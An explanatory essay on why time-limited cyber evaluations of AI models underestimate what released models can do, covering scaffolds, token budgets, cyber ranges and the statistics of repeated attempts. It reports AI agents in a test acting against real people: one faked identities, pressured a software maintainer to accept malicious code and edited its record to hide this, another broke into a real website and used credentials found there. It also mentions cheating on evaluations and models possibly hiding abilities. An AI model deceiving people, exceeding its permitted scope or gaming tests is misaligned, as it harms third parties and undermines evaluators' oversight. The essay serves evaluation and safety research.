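# What time-limited cyber evaluations of AI models miss about their use after release

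## What a cyber evaluation fixes and what changes after release

A cyber evaluation of an AI model tests how well the model can find weaknesses in software, exploit them and move through computer networks it has no right to enter. Developers, security companies and government institutes run these tests, often shortly before or after a model's release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the most active testers. Each result holds for one model under the conditions the evaluator chose. After release, other people use the model under their own conditions and may get more or less out of it than the evaluator did.

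### The parts of a test

A *model* is a trained network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that turns text into further text. It reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. A model cannot run a program or open a network connection by itself. To do that, it needs a *scaffold*, also called a harness, which is software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, records the work so far and prompts the model for its next step. A model and its scaffold, working on a task over many steps, make an *agent*.

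Some scaffolds give the model specialised tools, a persistent memory or other agents to work with. The main experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, used a plain scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning about its situation and taking an action. When the running record grows past 130,000 tokens, a summary written by the model replaces the older part.

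The *token budget* limits how much the agent can read and write in one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues count everything against it, including the model's intermediate reasoning, so long output from a network scan uses up the budget just as the model's writing does.

The simplest kind of target is a *capture-the-flag task* (CTF), a form that comes from hacking competitions. The agent connects to a vulnerable server and solves the task by finding and returning a hidden string of characters, the flag. A computer can grade the answer, so CTFs are easy to run in large numbers. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) points out that a typical CTF has only a handful of machines, which nearly always run Linux and can all reach one another, with few false trails and nobody watching for intruders. A *cyber range* is a simulated network where an agent can safely try an attack of many steps.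 The agent has to explore, back out of dead ends and apply what it learned in one part of the network to another.

Evaluators sometimes summarize a model's results on many tasks as a *time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes.

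*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, tools, scaffolds, larger budgets or further training. Ghanem described a laborious form in which an expert gives the agent hints between its steps on a hard task, to learn how close it is to a solution. Most evaluators deliberately put far less effort into the scores they publish. McFadyen and colleagues chose simple, general techniques to establish a lower bound that others could reproduce. AISI caps its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold so that it can compare new models with old ones, accepting that this understates what the new ones can do. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate a time horizon for them.

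### One evaluation from start to result

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The network has four subnets (separated sections) and about 20 machines, according to CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has used the range together with AISI. Its builders included an attack path, so a route to full takeover is guaranteed to exist, which is not the case in a real company's network.

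AISI assumes that the attacker has already gained a foothold, so the agent starts inside the network. Ghanem explained that there are many ways to get a foothold, and that his team wanted to know what an agent could do from there. The testers tell the agent to carry out the attack and then leave it to work alone. It issues a command, reads the output and decides on the next command. No defenders are at work on the network, and the agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, which makes the range easier than many real networks. In the high-budget protocol that McFadyen and colleagues describe, the agent learns whether it has completed the whole task but gets no feedback on partial progress. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the final objective or has used 100 million tokens. The evaluators count the steps it completed and then run the whole attack again.

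In April 2026 AISI put Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, through ten such attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the network in three of them, which no model had done before. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit. AISI concluded that the model is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, once it has been given network access.

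Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's underlying success rate. If three of them succeed, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a full 100-million-token run at roughly $85 on Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so cost does not explain the small number of attempts.

### What can change after release

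Before a cyber evaluation begins, the evaluator sets the model version, the scaffold, the token and time limits, the targets, the amount of human help, the agent's internet access and the state of the developer's safeguards. All of these can change after the model is released.

The evaluator receives a *checkpoint*, a saved state of the model's parameters, and the developer may continue training the model after handing it over. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, so the developer can also change or withdraw it later. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model. Its developer can no longer change the downloaded copies, as AISI points out, but anyone who has a copy can retrain it.

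Users also write their own scaffolds, and only their money limits how many tokens they use. In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy. The median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. A private person could pay for either. Evaluators are more limited by time than by money. Ghanem said that AISI often has only a short window before release to learn what it can and write its report.

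Evaluators also choose the targets, and they have begun to choose harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted route. AISI did not fully control the target, though, because a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services from the start. After release, people point the model at whatever interests them, from neglected home routers to banks with a security team on duty.

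In AISI's range tests, the agent works without human help. After release, a user with some skill can suggest another line of attack or take over a step when the agent gets stuck. AISI acknowledged that a human guide could improve the Zero Energy results, but did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the agents on Zero Energy had no internet connection. Evaluators decide this for each test, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes other evaluations with access to the open internet. Users outside the laboratory usually have a connection, which gives them access to manuals, published exploit code and other people's tools.

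Evaluators often face fewer safeguards than the public does. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter what users ask, monitor accounts and ban some of them. CAISI and AISI switch off the system-level safeguards of closed US models for their tests because they want to measure the most that the model can do, but the public versions have them on. Limits also vary between users of the same model. OpenAI has the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that it assesses as higher risk. Safeguards also change over time. The Decoder reported that OpenAI updated the safeguards of its model GPT-5.5 after AISI had tested them, and that AISI could not verify how well the final configuration held up. With open-weight models, people who have a copy can often undo the refusal training with little trouble, and no one can monitor what they run on their own machines.

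### Defining the gap

The difference between a test and later use can be written as

G(t) = F(M, T, t) − E(M, T)

E is the evaluator's estimate, the success rate of model M on tasks T with the evaluator's own scaffold, budget and time limit. F(t) is the best success rate anyone outside the evaluation has reached with the same model on the same tasks by month t after release, at or below a stated cost. The gap, G(t), is F(t) minus E. Suppose the evaluator measures 30%, and four months after release a university group reaches 50% while spending no more than $200 per attempt. Then G(4) is 20 percentage points.

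F is a rate, so calculating it requires counting failures as well as successes. A user who reports solving one range after an unknown number of tries hasn't given enough information to calculate F. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Someone who pays for ten attempts at $85 each will therefore nearly always succeed, using the same model and scaffold for which the evaluator reported 30%. So anyone who reports a gap has to say whether the cost cap applies to each attempt or to all attempts together.

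Because F is the best result so far, it cannot fall over time, and some of its rise may be luck. Suppose that twenty teams each make ten attempts with a model whose true success rate is 30%, and that none of them improves on the evaluator's setup. The chance that at least one team gets six or more successes is about 62%. That result would look like a gap of at least 30 points, but it would be due only to the number of teams trying. G can also be negative, for instance when the evaluator tested the model without safeguards and nobody outside has bypassed the safeguards on the released version.

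The formula is useful only if M and T stay the same on both sides. In tests on the range "The Last Ones", M changed. Mythos Preview solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and in May AISI reported 6 of 10. Both results carried the same model name, but AISI had received a newer checkpoint from Anthropic, and McFadyen and colleagues confirm that there were two. The range and the tester were the same, and no outside users were involved, so the rise is no evidence that users had learned to get more out of the model.

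The counts are also weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, the average of their results, their counts would still differ by three or more about 26% of the time. A second range, "Cooling Tower", is a stronger sign of improvement, because the April checkpoint could not complete it and the newer one solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change its estimates, as a new release would. Smaller shifts also occur. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 of 10 on "The Last Ones" for GPT-5.5, while AISI's May figures list 3 of 10.

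Different tasks can also produce a false gap. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on its own tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success of 100% on short tasks in network attack and 52% on short tasks in evading detection, but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. AISI then ran the model on Zero Energy, another hardened network, and it succeeded in all 11 completed runs. These findings can both be true, because "hardened" covers many kinds of network, and AISI's had no security team and a faulty router. The gap between the two results would therefore reflect the difference in targets.

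### Ability, use and harm

The gap concerns ability, meaning what a model can do when somebody sets it up well. Discussion of AI and hacking often confuses this with what people actually do with the model and the damage that results. AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. That claim is about the ability of models with their safeguards off, on a network without human defenders. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

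Whether someone uses a model's cyber ability in an attack depends on their own choices and the obstacles they face. In a passage that Mathur quotes, AISI lists several obstacles: an attacker faces safeguards and monitoring, has to turn the model's ability into initial access to a real network, and must avoid or outpace the people who defend it. Many people who could do this don't want to, but some do. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department.

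Harm depends on the victim as much as on the attacker. Some online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, were down for days after a hack that Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* calls AI-powered. A weak model can cause such an outage if the system is badly maintained, and a very able model can fail if the organisation isolates the intruder within minutes. To attribute the damage to a model's ability, an investigator would have to know which model the attackers used, how much of the work it did and whether they would have got in without it. Even then, the attack would not provide a value for F, because the tasks T on which evaluators measured E do not include a government department's network.

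## Why a short test cannot reproduce an open search

In a cyber evaluation, the evaluator searches for a way of running the model that lets it complete a task. They try a prompt, a scaffold and a budget, perhaps adjust them, and stop when the access period ends. After release, other people continue the search with no deadline. Together they are more likely to find a setup that works, even if none of them is more skilled than the evaluator.

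### What a success and a failure prove

An agent that takes over a simulated network without cheating can do so under those conditions, and later failures don't change that. Evaluators have to check for cheating, since AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a genuine success as a lower bound on the model's ability. It also cautions that an ability shown in one setting may not carry over to another, because test tasks only stand in for real ones.

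A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, but also because the prompt was poor, a tool was missing, the budget was too small or the agent was unlucky. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the most out of a model. A model that failed may succeed after further training or with a new scaffold. Such tests therefore establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI models can do, argues that a claim about ability that leaves out how the testers elicited it is only a claim about a testing configuration.

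A model could also hide what it can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a model which notices every distinction its evaluator draws could behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability. Anyone who concludes from behaviour alone that the ability is absent is therefore assuming that the model cooperated. According to the paper, giving the model more tokens would not expose such concealment, but a more discerning evaluator might.

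Repeated failures give some information about a model's true success rate. If that rate is *p*, the model fails ten independent runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 26%. Ten straight failures therefore exclude, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%. A model that succeeds one time in five would fail all ten runs about 11% of the time.

Ruling out lower success rates takes many more runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 trials without a success to rule out a rate of 1%, and 2,995 to rule out a rate of 0.1%. Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research laboratory, wrote about harmful chatbot outputs, but the arithmetic is the same for hacking attempts. A full run on "The Last Ones" costs $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 2,995 runs would cost about $255,000 for one model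 on one range.

Suppose a model succeeds once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who runs it ten times has a 1% chance of seeing a success. If 500 people each try ten times with the same model and scaffold, they make 5,000 attempts. The chance of at least one success is then above 99%, and the average number of successes is five. A success rate this low makes the tool useless for most work, but it may be enough for an attacker who needs to get into a system only once.

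This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If they all fail for the same reason, such as a widely used scaffold cutting off the output of a tool the agent needs, the five-thousandth attempt will fail just as the first did. The standard statistical correction for similar trials, which Kaur applies to AI tests, is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group of similar trials and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 5,000 attempts provide about as much information as 1,470 independent ones.

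The same problem affects the evaluator's work, and more severely. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, each based on the answer to the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. Similarly, an evaluator who spends a week improving a scaffold and then runs it ten times gets a rough success rate for that scaffold, but only one sample of what a week of work on the model can achieve. A second sample would require another team to start from scratch.

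A failed search can still be evidence that a model is safe. In one of Kaur's examples, a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. But to know that the campaign is this good, the tester has to try it on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests succeed against them. If no model has yet shown the ability, the tester has no reference model to use.

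### The best of many designs

A larger crowd also tries a wider variety of scaffolds. Suppose that all the scaffolds people might write for a model have true success rates that follow a normal distribution, with an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 8 points. These figures are invented. About two thirds of the designs would then score between 22% and 38%. The more independent designs people try, the higher the best of them is likely to be:

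| Independent designs tried | Expected success rate of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 20 | 45% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 56% |

An evaluator with time to try five designs can expect to report about 39%, while a thousand outside developers would find a design that reaches about 56% with the same model. These are true rates, so they don't include any luck in measuring them.

Returns diminish quickly, with an increase from 100 designs to 1,000 adding only six points. The variation among designs matters more than their number. If the standard deviation were 3 points, the best of 1,000 designs would have an expected rate of just under 40%, hardly better than the best of five in the table. Experiments would have to show whether real scaffolds differ as much as the table assumes.

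A normal distribution may also be the wrong model, because sometimes one design contains an idea that the others lack. Suppose one design in 200 includes a trick that raises the success rate to 80%. The best result then depends mostly on how many designs people try. Five designs have a 2.5% chance of including the trick, while a thousand have a chance above 99%.

Real users try fewer distinct designs than a count of users would imply, because most people download a popular scaffold and change little. If 1,000 users all run one of 20 basic designs with trivial changes, there are effectively only 20 designs, and the expected best rate falls from 56% to 45%. Partial copying has a similar effect. If designs share most of their parts, so that any two have a correlation of 0.75, the expected best rate among 1,000 is 43%, about the same as for 12 independent designs.

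When a developer publishes the scaffold that reaches 56%, everyone who downloads it can reach 56%, including people who could never have written it. They can also build on it. If another 1,000 variants average 56% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of them should reach about 66%. An evaluator with a week of access has time for few such rounds of copying and modification.

Individual successes can also spread. If an agent writes a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), the agent's owner can pass it to people who have never used the model. Publishing the exploit also warns defenders, who can then repair the flaw. Criminals therefore have a reason to keep their best results to themselves, which slows the spread among attackers. Security researchers usually have an incentive to publish, because that is how they build their reputations.

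### Weeks of access against months of use

The time outside testers get before a release varies by model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent testing organisation, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release, which just about meets the European standard. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, this is apparently the longest documented window among recent models.

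Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators given three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat tests that went wrong. Evaluators rely instead on existing tools and public benchmarks, which show the obvious dangers and give a rough idea of how capable the model is. Some testers prefer to give no verdict. According to miclchen, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, made no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take too long.

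Publishing quickly is useful because defenders want to know at once what a new model can do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and that security experts cited them widely. AISI is well funded for the field, with £360 million of government money, while its US counterpart, CAISI, will receive about $10 million this year. But even a well-funded institute has few people to assign to any one model. Ten specialists working full-time for a week would spend 400 hours on it, while a thousand outside users spending five hours each would put in 5,000 hours that week and continue the next.

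Developers could give outside testers more time, but Charnock and colleagues note that someone at the company has to supervise them and that a long evaluation may delay the release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the company releases a different version from the one tested. With wider access, a careless or dishonest tester could leak the developer's secrets or misuse an unprotected model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods already common in other industries.

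A trial in biology shows that careful research can take longer than the time between model releases. In the summer of 2025, a research group called Active Site recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. For eight weeks they tried laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. The AI group was not significantly better at completing all three core tasks. Four people spent more than a year preparing and running the trial. In a post on METR's blog giving a personal view, one of the people behind it writes that four new frontier models came out while it was running.

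The biological result doesn't apply directly to hacking, but the timing problem is the same. The post also suggests that even an eight-week trial could underestimate a model, because many participants may have been slow to learn how to use it (40% never uploaded an image, for example) and other people might need months to build tools and techniques that make it more useful. The author proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check whether the quick tests can be trusted. This would work if a company could still tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, but it would come too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

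### Private targets and the law

More time would not give a tester everything that an attacker has. A former employee may know which server nobody has updated for years, or that the help desk resets passwords for anyone who sounds hurried. An attacker can also buy a stolen password and start an agent from inside a particular company. The builders of a cyber range can imitate such weaknesses, but they have to invent them, and they will choose the kinds they already know about. Defenders have private knowledge too. A company can give a model its source code and network plans, and the model may then find flaws that no outside tester could have looked for.

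The law restricts testers further. In most countries it is a crime to break into a computer without the owner's permission, so an institute that wants to test whether an agent could get into a hospital's systems has to ask the hospital. Organisations that agree tend to take security more seriously than most, and they will want limits on what the agent may touch. Criminals ignore these restrictions and can try thousands of organisations until they find a weak one.

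### Containment as a limit on realism

Evaluators have tried to make their tests more realistic by giving agents access to the open internet. AISI did so because a capable human attacker would have that access and because agents needed to download tools. In July 2026 it ran a cyber-range challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the range. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

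In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but AISI admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

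The agents were trying to solve the range. No one had told them to deceive anyone, but they also hadn't been told what they were not allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted scope. AISI does not consider this a full explanation, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

OpenAI (2026) reports that at about the same time, another tester, Irregular, misconfigured an environment that was meant to run capture-the-flag tasks without internet access. The invented name of a target was also the address of a real website. The model broke into the site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, and then used login details it found there. Irregular paused the evaluations.

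AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default and now requires a justification for it in each evaluation. It is also adding finer network controls to its ranges, along with monitoring that can block an agent's actions in real time. These controls may preserve much of the realism, for example by letting an agent download tools but not write to anyone, but they also rule out some of what a criminal would do. Deceiving the maintainer of a widely used program is a recognised way of attacking the organisations that install it. For AISI it was a security incident, and a responsible tester cannot let an agent try it on a stranger to measure how often it works. A range can include simulated people for an agent to deceive, but the agent's success would depend on how gullible the designers had made them.

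### Why the field may stop short

None of this proves that people outside will do better than the evaluators, who have advantages such as versions of the model without refusal training, or permission to train it further for the task. Barnett and Thiergart accept that an evaluation could in principle rule out misuse if the evaluators were better than any attacker at getting dangerous work out of the model. The evaluation would need to find only the limit of what people can get out of the model, not the absolute limit of its ability. They doubt that current evaluations meet this condition, particularly when the attackers are states. Once a model's parameters are public or stolen, attackers have nearly the same advantages as the evaluators.

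Attackers also have to pay for their failures. At $85 per attempt and one success per 1,000 attempts, a success costs $85,000 on average. A gang that wants a ransom from a small firm will look for a cheaper method, but a state seeking a particular secret may consider that a low price. An outsider with a total budget of $1,000 could afford 11 attempts, barely more than AISI made with Mythos Preview.

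Detection can end a search long before the attacker runs out of money. Suppose that each failed attempt on a live network has a 1% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the attacker gets in before being discovered only about 9% of the time, however many attempts he can afford. The 99% in the earlier calculation applies only if nobody is watching, which is the case for part of an attack. Anyone can install a copy of a widely used program on their own computer and let agents attack it for months, and the owners of the real targets will see nothing until the attacker uses the finished exploit on them. The objection is therefore strongest for the later stages, when an intruder has to explore a network that exists in only one place.

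A search is also of little use if the searcher cannot recognise a success. In a capture-the-flag task, finding the hidden string confirms it. An attacker with a private copy of a program can run the exploit and see whether it works. On somebody else's network, it is harder to tell whether the stolen files are genuine, or whether the defenders have noticed and are only watching. If an agent makes 5,000 attempts, succeeds in five and falsely claims success in 2%, its owner must sort about 100 false reports from the five true ones, and each check on a live system risks detection.

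Many attackers will never look for the best result, because something simpler works. A criminal with a valid stolen password has no reason to spend weeks on a scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that skilled groups might also prefer to act directly, as long as models were not much better than people. They made an exception for models that offered something new or saved enough labour, which matters more now. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, which would pay for very little of a skilled hacker's time.

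These objections apply mainly to criminals and spies. The field also includes university groups, security companies and hobbyists, who work on their own copies of the target system or with its owner's permission. They risk little by failing and gain attention by beating the previous best score. Any one of them can raise the best field result, even if most attackers stay far below it. But when a better model appears, most people who build scaffolds move on to it, often within months, and a developer may withdraw the old one from its servers. The search for what the old model could do then ends unfinished, although many of its scaffolds will also run on its successor.

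## Experiments that give the same model more tokens and time

The token budget is the easiest condition for an evaluator to vary. The evaluator keeps the model, tasks and scaffold the same and raises only the limit, so any rise in the score shows part of the gap before outsiders use the model.

### Raising the limit

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment by AISI and Irregular on models released up to and including November 2025. Each organisation ran some of its private cyber tasks with much higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step by the agent. Both condensed the record of earlier work during each attempt.

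Such an experiment needs only one set of runs. McFadyen and colleagues, who reuse AISI's cyber data, let each attempt run up to the high limit and note the token count at which it succeeds. An attempt that succeeds after 12 million tokens counts as a success only at limits of 12 million or more. Averaging over all attempts gives a success rate for each limit up to the highest. This method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a lower limit.

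Recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the budget that evaluators typically allow, succeeding more often and solving some tasks for the first time. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a suite of 71 tasks, the number in McFadyen and colleagues' data, that would be about six tasks that an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded as beyond the model's ability. Older models gained less from larger budgets. According to AISI, many of them stalled early because they lost track of their work or could not recover from a mistake, so a larger budget mostly added cost.

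Old and new models ran on the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the difference lies in the models. But AISI could not say how much the scaffold contributed, and it made too few attempts to measure success rates precisely. The wider data set supports the main finding. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models with five attempts at each task, and at 50 million tokens all ten were still improving by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. AISI's later post *More compute, more capability* reports still higher scores for the latest models at budgets above 100 million tokens, so the 50-million-token results are also lower bounds.

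### How far the line can go

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token count, which means that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. To show why this matters, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The budget has grown 25-fold, or by log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 doublings, and the success rate by 25 points, so each doubling is worth about 5.4 points:

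p(B) ≈ 5 + 5.4 × log₂(B ÷ 2 million)

Here p is the success rate in per cent and B is the budget in tokens. The first doubling adds 2 million tokens per attempt and the doubling from 25 million to 50 million adds 25 million, but each raises the success rate by the same 5.4 percentage points. Another doubling, to 100 million, would bring the rate to about 35%.

The formula describes the range between its two points and soon gives impossible results outside it. At 1 million tokens, it gives a success rate slightly below zero. It reaches 100% at about 400 billion tokens and exceeds 100% beyond that. At the speed of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, a single attempt of 400 billion tokens would take more than nine years.

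AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time the task takes a skilled human, across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. When the human time doubles, the tokens needed rise by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2. A larger budget therefore brings longer tasks within reach. If an evaluator's tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of their length, the score climbs in a straight line. It stops climbing when the suite runs out of longer tasks, or when the remaining ones require something the model cannot do at any budget. The slope depends on both the model and the tasks the evaluator collected.

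Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two effects that a single curve mixes together. An agent may need more tokens because the job is long, as a person needs more hours to write a longer program, or it may use them to do better on a job it already had enough tokens to finish. Evidence for the first effect is little help in estimating the second. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds diminishing returns to inference scaling, and an eventual plateau, among models from every release period it examines. It also finds that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget. To make up for having only a tenth of the training compute, a user has to spend about 25 times as much on running the model.

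An outsider could also split the 50 million tokens in AISI's example into 25 separate attempts of 2 million each. The 5% success rate for attempts of that length is an average over many tasks, so it does not show how much repeating them would help. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for one long attempt. If the model instead solves one task in twenty every time and the other nineteen never, repeating the short attempts gains nothing and only a higher limit can help.

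joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, maintains that a single attempt typically levels off and that many shorter ones can produce the same gains. McFadyen and colleagues tested this outside cybersecurity. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, ten short attempts overtook one long attempt only once the total budget had reached 5 to 10 million tokens. Splitting the budget also helped newer models less. An intrusion into a network resembles these tasks more than it resembles a quiz, since each step depends on the state in which the last one left the machines, so very short attempts are probably a poor way to spend the money there.

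### Software tasks with little left to gain

AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains from large token budgets may not hold for all software engineering tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found little gain on SWE-Bench Pro, which asks agents to change real software projects. Evaluators typically allow up to about 16 million tokens on this benchmark, and raising the limit to 30 million improved scores by 0.3 percentage points on average.

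The agents mostly left the extra tokens unused. When McFadyen and colleagues told them whether each answer was correct, 31% of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer, and only 0.3% ended because the tokens ran out. A higher limit does not help an agent that keeps repeating a mistake, though a different scaffold might get it to try something else.

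The gain from a larger token budget also depends on the starting budget. AISI found a gain of about 25% on software tasks, including SWE-Bench Pro, between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The usual budget for SWE-Bench Pro is large enough to capture most of that gain, but many cyber evaluations used budgets well below what they would have needed to do the same. Much longer software projects can use far more tokens. In MirrorCode, a test from the research organisation Epoch in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens and made progress that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

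AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with nothing to run or test, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. Hacking provides frequent feedback, such as whether a login worked. The strong gains on cyber tasks fit this explanation, but the experiments did not rule out other differences between the benchmarks as the cause.

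### Cost per success

Someone who wants a task done cares more about the total cost than about the success rate of one attempt. Irregular proposed measuring *cost per success*, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number that succeed. It estimates what a person should expect to pay for one success.

Suppose that tokens cost $0.20 per million and an evaluator makes 100 attempts at one hard task. The figures are invented, and for simplicity every attempt is billed for its full token limit. With a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, the attempts cost $200 and 10 succeed, or $20 per success. The evaluator then lets the 90 failed attempts continue to 20 million tokens, which costs another $180, and 30 more succeed. The total is now $380 for 40 successes, or $9.50 each. Letting the remaining 60 continue to 50 million tokens costs another $360 and produces only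 five more successes, which raises the average cost per success to about $16.

The curve falls at first because a low limit cuts off attempts that were about to succeed, after the operator has paid for most of the work. It rises later because the attempts still running are mostly hopeless: the agent made a fatal error hours earlier or is pursuing a wrong lead. The rise begins when an additional success costs more than the average success so far. In the example, the last five successes cost $72 each. AISI and Irregular both found this fall and rise on their difficult tasks.

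AISI recommends using the lowest point of the curve to learn most of what a model can do without overspending. In the example, the success rate is 40% there and 45% at the highest limit, so an evaluator who stops at the lowest point misses five percentage points. An attacker who can retry as often as he likes would also stop there, abandon any unfinished runs and start again. An attacker with only one chance, for example because a stolen password expires tomorrow, would let the agent keep running. The evaluator also has to test past the lowest point to find it, and can't plot a cost per success for a task on which no run has succeeded.

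These experiments were cheap for a well-funded institute. Attempts under AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's average cost per attempt ranged from less than $1 on its easier tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. The expense comes from repeating the attempts across many tasks and models.

### Time horizons under a cap

AISI calculates its time horizons from success rates, so they also depend on the token budget, which AISI caps at 2.5 million tokens per task for this series. In November 2025 it estimated that the 80% time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and almost sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months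 when any one model is left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

By then the suite was running out of tasks hard enough to challenge the models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth every time when AISI removed the cap.

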